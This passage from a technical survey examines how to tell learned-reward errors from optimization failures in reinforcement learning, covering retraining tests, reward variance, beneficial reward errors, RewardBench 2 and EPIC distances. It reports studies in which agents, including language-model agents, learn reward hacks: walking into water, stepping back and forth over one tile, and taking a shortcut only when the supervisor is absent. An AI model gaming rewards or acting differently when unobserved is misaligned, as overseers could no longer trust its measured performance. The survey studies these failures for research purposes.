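An agent may also need to reach a flaw many times before it learns to exploit it. Suppose the chance of reaching the flaw starts at 1 in 100,000 per episode and doubles with every visit. After ten visits, it is about 1 in 100. The average wait is 100,000 episodes for the first visit, 50,000 for the second and so on, so the ten visits take about 200,000 episodes in total. This assumes the agent forgets nothing between visits, but in practice, updates from ordinary episodes may lower the chance again.

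Two algorithms could reach a flaw in the reward equally often and still differ in whether they learn to exploit it. SAC reuses old data, so it can learn from the same visit many times, while a single visit influences PPO only briefly.

### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to have a flaw that is hard to find. They used it in PointMaze, where a wall stands between the agent and the goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it gives more reward than at the goal.

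The mirage state is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall. An agent that moves at random rarely gets there. An expert is even less likely to, because the state is not on or near the best route to the goal. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat measures that compare reward functions without training. Those measures rated it close to the true reward when the data came from only the random agent or only the expert.

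The retraining test detected the flaw. New policies trained on Mirage had a mean true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. The 95 percent confidence interval for Mirage, −32.0 to −28.4, is too narrow for any of the nine runs to have scored near −5. In the maze with the moved wall, the mean was −29.1 for Mirage and −6.59 for the true reward.

PPO consistently found a state that both random and expert policies tend to miss, probably because a partly trained policy behaves like a mixture of the two. Gleave and colleagues also collected data from such a mixture, which had a 5 percent chance at each step of switching between expert and random actions. The expert actions often took it around the wall, and the random ones made it stray from the goal. A policy that is still learning to reach the goal probably does much the same, so the correct part of Mirage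 may have led PPO toward the flawed part.

No reported run on Mirage missed the mirage state. In such a run, the optimizer would have received exactly the rewards that the true reward gives, so its policy would probably have scored about −5. If −30.4 is roughly the true return of Mirage's optimal policy, the reward error is about 25 points whether or not a run finds the state. In a run that missed the state, an optimization effect of about −25 would have hidden this error.

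Gleave and colleagues conclude from Mirage that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the retraining test, is predictive only for the transitions visited during testing. PPO's success in this small maze is therefore little reassurance about a larger environment, where the route to the goal might not pass near the flaw.

### More sampler training, worse relearners

Exploration also affects which errors a learned reward contains. In preference learning, people compare segments of the sampler's behavior, so parts of the environment the sampler avoids have little influence on the reward. The HalfCheetah and grid experiments by McKinney and colleagues show how this affects retraining.

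The true reward in HalfCheetah combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. McKinney and colleagues used it to generate artificial preferences for 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments in each run. They learned the reward over 50 rounds and trained the sampler with SAC.

Increasing the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, produced better samplers but worse relearners.

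The spread of the preference data may explain this. In an example run with 8 million steps, the segments were concentrated at high true returns, while in one with 1 million steps they covered the range more evenly. A sampler that trains longer between rounds soon becomes good, so most of the comparisons are then between two segments of good running.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network overfits to this high-reward region and learns too little about the path from low to high reward. A relearner starts with random weights, so it needs that part of the reward to get from stumbling to running, while a sampler that already runs well does not.

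They present this explanation as a hypothesis. One could test it by replacing some of the good segments in the 8-million-step data with poor ones, refitting the reward and training new relearners on it. If the explanation is right, the relearners should improve even with the same number of comparisons.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* provides some indirect support. When the researchers replaced the method's usual reference policy with a randomly initialized one, the results hardly changed. They conclude that the reference policy's coverage of states and actions matters more than its performance. Poor behavior can therefore be useful in preference data, although this experiment didn't vary the amount of poor behavior in the data.

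Thin data could leave the reward nearly flat or misleading at low speeds, making it hard to optimize. It could also give the reward a bad optimum, with some strange movement scoring higher than fast running. The true returns are consistent with both explanations.

### Spurious rewards outside the data

McKinney and colleagues found a clearer mechanism in a 20-by-20 grid called "stay inside". A wall with a two-cell gap divides the grid into an inside half and an outside half. The true reward ranges from −1 to +10 and favors staying inside. They repeated the experiment with 20 seeds, using 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments for each learned reward.

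The samplers usually stayed inside, as they should, so there was often too little data about the outside half to constrain the reward there. The network sometimes gave an outside cell a high reward by accident, which McKinney and colleagues call a "reward delusion". If this reward is higher than any inside, the optimal policy goes to that cell.

McKinney and colleagues computed the relearners' policies in this grid with a solver, and the erratic results described earlier came from rewards learned by a single network. They then replaced that network with an ensemble of five. Each network learned from a different random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalized outputs. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about as well as before, so their performance alone would not have shown the improvement.

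Averaging networks can help because it shrinks independent errors. In an invented example, about 200 outside cells have random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest reward inside is 2. The largest of 200 such errors is about 2.7 on average, so a single network will usually give some outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. If the errors of five networks are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by √5. The largest error is then about 1.2, so the optimal policy stays inside.

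Averaging doesn't remove errors that the networks share. If all five learn that cells near the gap are good, because the data never show otherwise, the average contains the same mistake. The HalfCheetah rewards each came from a single network, so the experiments don't show whether an ensemble would have helped there.

### One relearner explored and the other did not

The two experiments use different optimizers as well as different tasks. The HalfCheetah relearner trained with the sampler's algorithm and hyperparameters, although McKinney and colleagues normalized its reward slightly differently. The relearner could respond only to flaws it reached. The solver in the grid took every cell into account, so a delusion in a cell could affect its policy even if no agent had ever visited that cell.

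The grid results therefore show that the learned rewards had bad optimal policies, but not that a policy trained by trial and error would have found the delusions. The samplers did well with the same entropy weight and discount factor as the solver, which suggests that a learning agent might often miss the delusions. But the samplers' rewards kept changing, and new comparisons could have corrected any delusion a sampler reached. Training a new agent from scratch on the frozen grid rewards would settle whether it finds the delusions.

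In HalfCheetah, relearners failed after trial-and-error training. Nobody can compute the optimal policies for its rewards, so it is unknown whether those policies would fail too. The evidence for delusions comes only from the grid, so delusions may not have caused the HalfCheetah failures.

Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues makes that assumption less certain. They varied the sampler's budget in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching another. Both the samplers and relearners improved at first and then leveled off. Larger budgets did not noticeably harm the relearners, even though a direct comparison with the true reward suggested the learned rewards were getting worse after 400,000 steps.

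McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task, the sampler either finds the optimal policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. This would make the gradual decline they saw in HalfCheetah unlikely here.

The solver is another possible explanation, because it doesn't have to find high reward by trial and error and so can do well even when the reward gives little guidance along the way. If poor guidance caused the decline in HalfCheetah, the decline should disappear when a solver replaces the learning agent. The grid result fits that prediction, but it isn't strong evidence because the task was also much easier.

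McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards are simple. The HalfCheetah reward, for example, is essentially a linear function of the reward network's input. They don't know whether the same mechanism causes relearning failures in harder tasks, or whether less sampler training and reward ensembles would help there.

### Recent experiments on exploration

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have frozen a learned reward, varied only the exploration method and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with SAC, which changed how the policies learned as well as how they explored. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* varied the seed and length of retraining, but not the exploration method.

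The closest experiment uses hand-written rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In some of these, the agent trains on a visible reward while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task (four in this study) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

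In the Island Navigation grid, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point at every step. The visible and hidden rewards are the same, so any shortfall in score must come from training. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, since both end the episode, and dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering aimlessly. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs did not, so most of these runs would have made a perfect reward look bad.

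Çağatan and Zhao also tried to make the models explore more in a grid called Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a shortcut. The hidden reward always penalizes the shortcut, but the visible reward does so only when a supervisor is present. They prompted the models to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. The models explored more at first but settled on the shortcut once they found it. Showing them their last ten steps instead of their last two made no difference.

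Changing the entropy bonus didn't help either. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits as before, and with 0.1 they produced incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the bonus varies individual tokens (the small pieces of text a model generates one at a time), while finding a better strategy requires sticking to a different course of action. The corridor has the same problem, because random steps rarely take the agent far.

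The paper attributes the failures in all the environments to poor exploration, but this explanation is more convincing for Island Navigation than for Absent Supervisor. When no supervisor is present, taking the shortcut is the best policy under the visible reward. An agent that had explored everything would still take it, so the loss from taking the shortcut is due to an error in the reward.

Their Boat Race results have a similar problem. The agent should complete laps but can earn visible reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. Çağatan and Zhao report that the trained models never tried completing laps. These models earned a visible reward of about 22 from the exploit, while a much larger model that completed laps in a separate test earned about 24. If episodes were the same length in both tests, the trained models would have had little incentive to switch to laps even if they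 had tried them.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, varied exploration under a fixed learned reward, but they did so to make language models' answers more diverse. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that adds a bonus for unfamiliar text. A small network predicts the model's internal representation of the text after the next token, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is worse. The bonus is zero whenever the model picks its most likely token.

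The bonus made answers more diverse without lowering the learned reward much. On a summarization task, for example, a model with 2 billion parameters rose from 0.21 to 0.28 on a measure of varied wording, and its average learned reward rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The reward model used in training also produced these quality scores, so an answer that exploited it would have received a high score. The scores therefore can't show whether the wider exploration found more flaws.

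Sun and colleagues also report higher scores on MT-Bench, a separate set of test questions graded by GPT-4. This is some evidence that the bonus did not increase reward hacking, but those questions may not expose the same flaws as the training prompts.

The bonus also changes what the policy is trained to maximize. It is supposed to fade as the prediction network improves, but Sun and colleagues normalize it within each answer, which may keep it from fading. The policy may therefore give up some learned reward for novelty even at the end of training. To isolate the effect of exploration, an experimenter could remove the bonus partway through, continue training on the frozen reward alone, and have independent judges score the final answers.

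## What changes when the new policy starts from a pretrained language model

In control tasks, the relearner usually starts from random weights. That does not work for language models, because a random network would almost never write a sentence, let alone a good answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. So the "new" policy in a language-model test is a copy of a pretrained model, which developers have usually fine-tuned on example answers.

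During training, the reward model (the field's usual name for a learned reward) scores only the answers the policy writes, so the starting policy largely determines which answers get a score. If the starting policy always replies in formal prose, training will not show how the reward model scores a joke.

A policy that starts from a pretrained language model is probably less likely to fail because the reward guides early learning poorly. McKinney and colleagues suspected that their HalfCheetah relearners failed this way, because the reward gave poor guidance on the way from stumbling to running. A pretrained model can already write competent answers, so it needs less of this guidance. But the test also becomes less independent, because the relearner may be an exact copy of the model whose answers people compared. It then starts by writing the kind of answers the reward model has the most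 data on, and the reward model's flaws on other kinds of answers may never affect the relearner's score.

### How the training works

Most developers train language models on a reward with a policy-gradient method. The policy generates answers to a prompt, the frozen reward model scores them, and an update makes answers more likely if they scored above a baseline and less likely if they scored below it. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline. PPO uses a second network that predicts the score, and also limits the size of each update. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has the policy generate several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. GRPO, described earlier, uses the average score of the whole group.

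Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so that training maximizes

E[R̂(y)] − λ · KL(π, π₀)

where y is an answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, the optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R̂(y)/λ). With λ = 0.05, an answer that scores one unit higher than another gains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, in relative probability. If the scores differ by only 0.02, the factor is 1.5. The spread of a reward model's scores therefore affects the optimal policy, just as it does with an entropy bonus.

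Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone and just picks the answer with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that policy-gradient training also needs the scores to be far enough apart, which accuracy doesn't measure.

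They measure this distance by the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward across the starting policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent answers. Their experiments used RLOO with two answers per prompt, so the update depends on the difference between the two scores. When the scores are nearly equal, the policy hardly changes.

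Suppose a model gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, but the reward variance is 0.0001 under the first and 0.25 under the second, and the first produces a gradient 50 times smaller.

In this example, multiplying the narrow scores by 50 would remove the difference. But Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. They point out that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so a larger scale also amplifies the noise in the estimate. Multiplying every score by the same factor also cannot help a reward model that separates the answers to some prompts but not others.

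Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. If V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in V therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. It holds for any policy that generates text token by token, although its constants depend on the network, the answer length and the KL penalty. Since the bound is only a minimum, high variance does not guarantee fast training.

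A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy, in a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable weight. One model ranks every pair correctly but gives all answers almost the same score, so the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The other gives a high score to one good answer and ranks all the rest in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, this second model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2 percent, yet the true reward rises in a time inversely proportional to the good answer's starting probability.

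The accurate model in this comparison has no reward error, because its highest-scoring answer is truly the best. The slow progress therefore comes entirely from optimization. Best-of-n sampling with this model would always select the best of the n answers, because the model ranks them perfectly.

### Measuring reward variance in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained copies of Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward, both to label the preference data and to score the trained policies.

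They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. For 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the prompts, the preference pairs were on-policy, meaning the starting policy had written both answers. The remaining pairs were off-policy and came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. A sixth reward model was a copy of the true reward with the scores for half the prompts multiplied by 0.001. This kept every ranking correct but almost erased the differences between answers to those prompts.

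| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Altered true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

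The variances are comparable because the researchers rescaled each reward to have the same total variance over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. A value of 0.630 therefore means roughly 63 percent of the variation is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and doesn't help training, because the policy cannot choose its prompts.

Training on the altered true reward raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true score leveled off sooner under the learned rewards, and it could fall as the policy began to exploit errors in those rewards.

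After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the altered one strongly affects them because it combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. The rank correlation with variance was 0.71, a value that six unrelated pairs of numbers would reach about 7 percent of the time.

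Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy also fall together, so we cannot tell from their results which of the two matters more. The altered true reward separates them, but it is an extreme case. If a score difference of 1 between two answers is shrunk to 0.001, the remaining difference changes their relative probability in the optimal policy by only 2 percent at the KL coefficient of 0.05 used here. Even unlimited training would barely change the answers to those prompts, except through what the policy learned from other prompts. This is still an optimization effect, because the KL penalty is part of the optimizer, but more training steps would not remove it.

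### The best reward model depends on the starting model

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a ranking of reward models can change with the starting policy. Suppose a correct program in Python and a correct program in Java are equally good. One reward model gives 1 to the Python program and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for the Java program. If the starting policy almost never writes Java, nearly all its answers get −1 from the Java reward model, so the reward barely varies and provides little signal for training. The ranking reverses for a starting policy that almost never writes Python.

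Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this example. They gave all the starting policies the same average true reward, so differences in that average can't explain the reversal. Neither reward model is better in itself, and both have an optimal policy that gives a good answer.

They then trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models on four public reward models, which had scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting model, and it was not always the most accurate one.

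Reward variance alone did not identify the best reward model either. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every starting policy, and policies trained on it made the largest gains in learned reward. Those gains did not carry over to the true reward because the model was inaccurate. A poor true score after training can therefore result from either an error in the reward or a flat objective.

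### Errors on answers the model rarely writes

A retraining test in a control task cannot detect an error on a transition that the agent never makes. For language models, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved the stronger result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an error on sufficiently improbable answers has almost no effect even if training uses exact gradients, which take every possible answer into account.

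Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite set of answers. Each answer has a list of numbers called features, and the policy computes a logit from them, which a softmax function turns into a probability. Let Z be the set of answers on which the learned and true rewards differ, and Δ the largest difference. Now train one policy on each reward from the same start. Up to training time T, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of answers differ by at most ε if

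π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. With ε = 0.05, Δ = 1 and B = 1, the threshold is about 4.5 in a million at T = 1. At T = 2 it is about 2 in ten billion.

These training times are short. Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and each answer has its own logit. Exact training raises the probability of the better answer to only 62 percent at T = 1 and 72 percent at T = 2. The condition for the guarantee therefore becomes very strict before the policy has moved far. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so errors on more probable answers can also be harmless.

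The condition concerns the total probability of all the wrongly scored answers. Any single long answer is improbable, with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰ if it has 100 tokens and each has a probability of one half. But if a reward model overrates confident answers in general, those answers may together make up a fifth of what the policy writes, and the theorem then gives no protection.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

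In the simplest version of this setting, each answer has its own logit, which changes at the rate

π(y) · (R̂(y) − average learned reward)

An answer becomes more likely during training if it scores above the policy's current average, and its probability rises faster if it is already common. Shang and colleagues use this rule to derive several kinds of error, some of which can overlap.

| True reward of the answer | Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
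|---|---|---|
| Low | Above the best answer's score | Harmful, because the policy can learn reward hacking |
| Low | Between the starting average and the best answer's score | Harmful if the answer starts out more likely than the best one, because training can stall on it |
| Anything but the highest | Below the starting average | Benign, because the answer generally doesn't gain probability |
| Any | Any, on a very improbable answer | Benign, because it barely affects training |
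| Mediocre | Low | Beneficial if the answer starts out more likely than the best one |

The beneficial kind is surprising because training on a wrong reward gives a better result. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a decent answer 29 percent of the time, and each of 70 poor answers 1 percent of the time. The true rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, respectively, the values Shang and colleagues used in a simulation. The average reward is −0.46. The excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.46, or about 0.015, and the decent answer's at 0.29 × 1.26, or about 0.37.

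The decent answer's logit grows 25 times as fast because the answer is much more common. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the excellent answer becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward. Later, when nearly all answers are decent, the average reward approaches 0.8. The excellent answer is then rare and its reward is only 0.2 above the average, so further progress is very slow.

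If a learned reward wrongly gives the decent answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. Only the excellent answer is above that average, so training raises its probability from the start. Both rewards have the same optimal policy, so neither has reward error. A test with a limited budget could still score the true reward near 0.8 and the faulty one near 1.

The paper proves that training can take arbitrarily longer under the true reward than under the faulty one if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the best answer's starting probability is p, the training time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most proportional to 1/p under the faulty one. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only as p^(−1/13), so the best answer must be ten trillion times rarer for the ratio to grow tenfold. The actual ratio may be larger, since the first bound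 is a minimum and the second a maximum.

The delay also depends on the answers' features. If the decent and excellent answers have similar features, updates that favor one also favor the other, so learning the decent answer can help the policy reach the excellent one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the excellent one.

Stalling also occurred with a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if both were. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the partial reward could lead it to learn only the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. In some other cases,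 only the partial reward worked, so the starting probabilities alone do not determine the outcome.

### Ranking accuracy as a predictor of training results

If errors differ this much in their effects, the number of misranked pairs should predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues tested this by training four language models with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The language models were from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and had 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again served as the true reward.

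Researchers compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores errors likely to be benign. When a reward model scores a worse answer above a better one, this version doesn't count the error if every worse answer in the comparison scores below the starting policy's average. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it can therefore give the same reward model different values for different starting policies.

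The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations for every version of accuracy stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to pairs with improbable answers did not consistently help, so errors on rare answers are probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts poorly.

Thirteen reward models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. An observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so accuracy might be a moderately good predictor for some of these models. But the researchers got similar results with GRPO, with another set of prompts and with a different stand-in for the true reward, so the weak correlation does not seem to be specific to one setup.

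### Best-of-n and PPO give different verdicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a reward model's accuracy is more useful for some optimizers than for others. Its 1,865 prompts cover subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

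The first experiment used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. Across the reward models, the average test score had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

They then trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of these or similar reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a reference version trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor PPO results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the reference if they suited the training setup. Within this range, the retraining test could hardly distinguish a mediocre reward model from a good one.

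Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, meaning they started from different fine-tuned models. In these runs, some reward models with top benchmark scores brought little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

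A reward model from the same model family as the policy can still suit it badly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training, yet a reward model built from the Llama version worked poorly for the Tulu policy.

It isn't clear whether these failures come from the reward or from optimization. The reward model may give the policy's typical answers nearly equal scores, which would make the objective flat, as Razin and colleagues describe. Or PPO may have moved the policy toward unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Best-of-16 would be less affected by either problem, because it uses only the ranking of the scores and stays within 1.8 nats of the starting policy. The learned scores during training would help distinguish these two explanations, since they would hardly rise if the objective were flat but would rise if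 PPO had moved toward wrongly scored answers.

The PPO results also look somewhat better than those of a typical run, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model over a variety of hyperparameters. This makes a good reward model less likely to fail because of one bad setting, but it also hides any decline after the best checkpoint, which is where overoptimization would appear.

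Benchmark prompts can contribute to the problem. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the gain in true reward much less well when measured on this benchmark's examples than when measured on the prompts used for training.

### Changing only the reward model

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models by training a new policy on each. It trains generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. The method uses a small set of human critiques to teach a second model which points a good critique should cover, and this second model then helps train the reward model.

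To compare this method with three others, they used each of the four to train a reward model from Gemma3-12B. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each reward model, using GRPO for 100 steps on the same prompts. The table also gives each reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
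| None (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Trained only to choose correctly | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF are earlier methods that also learn from human critiques. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, while the other two tests use a language model to judge them.

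Every run used the same starting policy, algorithm, prompts and number of steps, so none of these can explain the differences between the trained policies. The new reward model also came first on every measure, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who plans to train this policy in this way.

The smaller differences could be due to chance, because the table gives one score per policy and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gain from 84.84 to 87.06 is 12 more prompts answered correctly. With each of the three other reward models, the policy answered 4 to 7 fewer prompts correctly, which is too small a drop to conclude that they made the policy worse.

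If the advantage is real, it could come from better rankings or from scores that are easier to optimize. The difference matters for longer training, because a reward model that only speeds up the first 100 steps could lose its lead later, as in the overoptimization curves described earlier. Li and colleagues also used only one starting policy for this comparison, and the reward models might rank differently with another.

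## Comparing reward functions without training a policy

One way to avoid confusing a bad reward with bad training is to compare the reward functions directly, without training a policy. In a benchmark, both the learned reward R̂ and the true reward R are available as functions, so an experimenter can apply them to the same transitions and measure how far apart they are. The hard part is choosing a measure of distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that an ordinary numerical distance can overstate or understate the difference between two rewards. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 gives a function that is far from the original but ranks all policies in the same order. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

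Researchers have since designed distances that avoid this problem. None requires an optimizer, but someone still has to choose the transitions or trajectories on which to compare the rewards, and that choice can determine the result, as the optimizer can in a retraining test.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) as an alternative to retraining. The experimenter first chooses a coverage distribution D, a set of weighted transitions. The calculation then has three steps.

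1. Remove potential shaping by replacing each reward R with C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ], where S, S′ and A are independent random states and actions.
2. Draw transitions from D and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Step 1 works because shaping changes the average reward for leaving a state by as much as it changes each individual reward, so subtracting the average cancels the potential at s. The potential at s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant added to every reward.

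To see the cancellation, suppose there are only two states, X and Y, all four moves between them have equal weight, and γ is 0.9. The original reward is 1 for any move that ends in Y, and the shaped version adds a potential of 10 at Y.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
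| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The raw values of the two rewards have a correlation of only 0.71, but after step 1 the rewards are identical, so their distance is zero. Scaling has no effect either, because it doesn't change the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of -1 gives 1.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a retraining test would miss. For example, the grid rewards Path and Cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though the same behavior is optimal under both as long as the agent never slips.

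### How much the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the true return that an optimal policy for the learned reward can lose:

J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̂\*) ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

The left side is the reward error. The optimization effect is absent because both policies are optimal for their own rewards. On the right, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward's values, and K measures how well D covers the two policies. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times the transition's weight in D is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step.

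The bound is very loose, even in a tiny environment. A grid with 9 states and 4 actions has 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 combinations of state, action and next state, so uniform coverage gives each a weight of 1/324. If an optimal policy is certain to make a particular transition at some step, K has to be 324. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 16 × 324 × 100 = 518,400, before multiplying by the norm.

Suppose the norm is 1 and the best and worst policies differ by 100 in true return. The bound then rules something out only if the distance is below 100/518,400, or about 0.0002, which requires a correlation above 0.9999999. Leaving out impossible transitions helps somewhat. If each move in the grid has only one possible outcome, only 36 of the 324 combinations can occur, and covering those uniformly reduces the multiplier to 57,600.

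The theorem still shows that as the distance approaches zero, so does the reward error, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, provided D covers the optimal policies there. But an experimenter who finds a distance of 0.05 has to judge from experience whether that is small.

### Coverage as the hidden choice

The Mirage reward, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, shows how much the distance can depend on the coverage distribution D. Gleave and colleagues computed EPIC distances in PointMaze using coverage distributions from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

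| Reward | Random behavior | Expert behavior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preference learning | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

When measured on expert behavior, Mirage is as close to the true reward as the true reward is to itself (the 0.05 is approximation error). When measured on random behavior, it appears closer to the true reward than the regression and preference rewards, both of which trained good policies. Only the mixture shows that Mirage is about as far from the true reward as AIRL's state-only reward is. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same frozen reward by measuring it on different behavior, just as they could by retraining with different algorithms.

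The regret bound still holds here because K becomes enormous. An agent that optimizes Mirage heads for the mirage state, and expert behavior gives the transitions there almost no weight. But calculating K requires knowing where the optimal policy for the learned reward goes, which means solving the optimization problem that using the distance was supposed to avoid.

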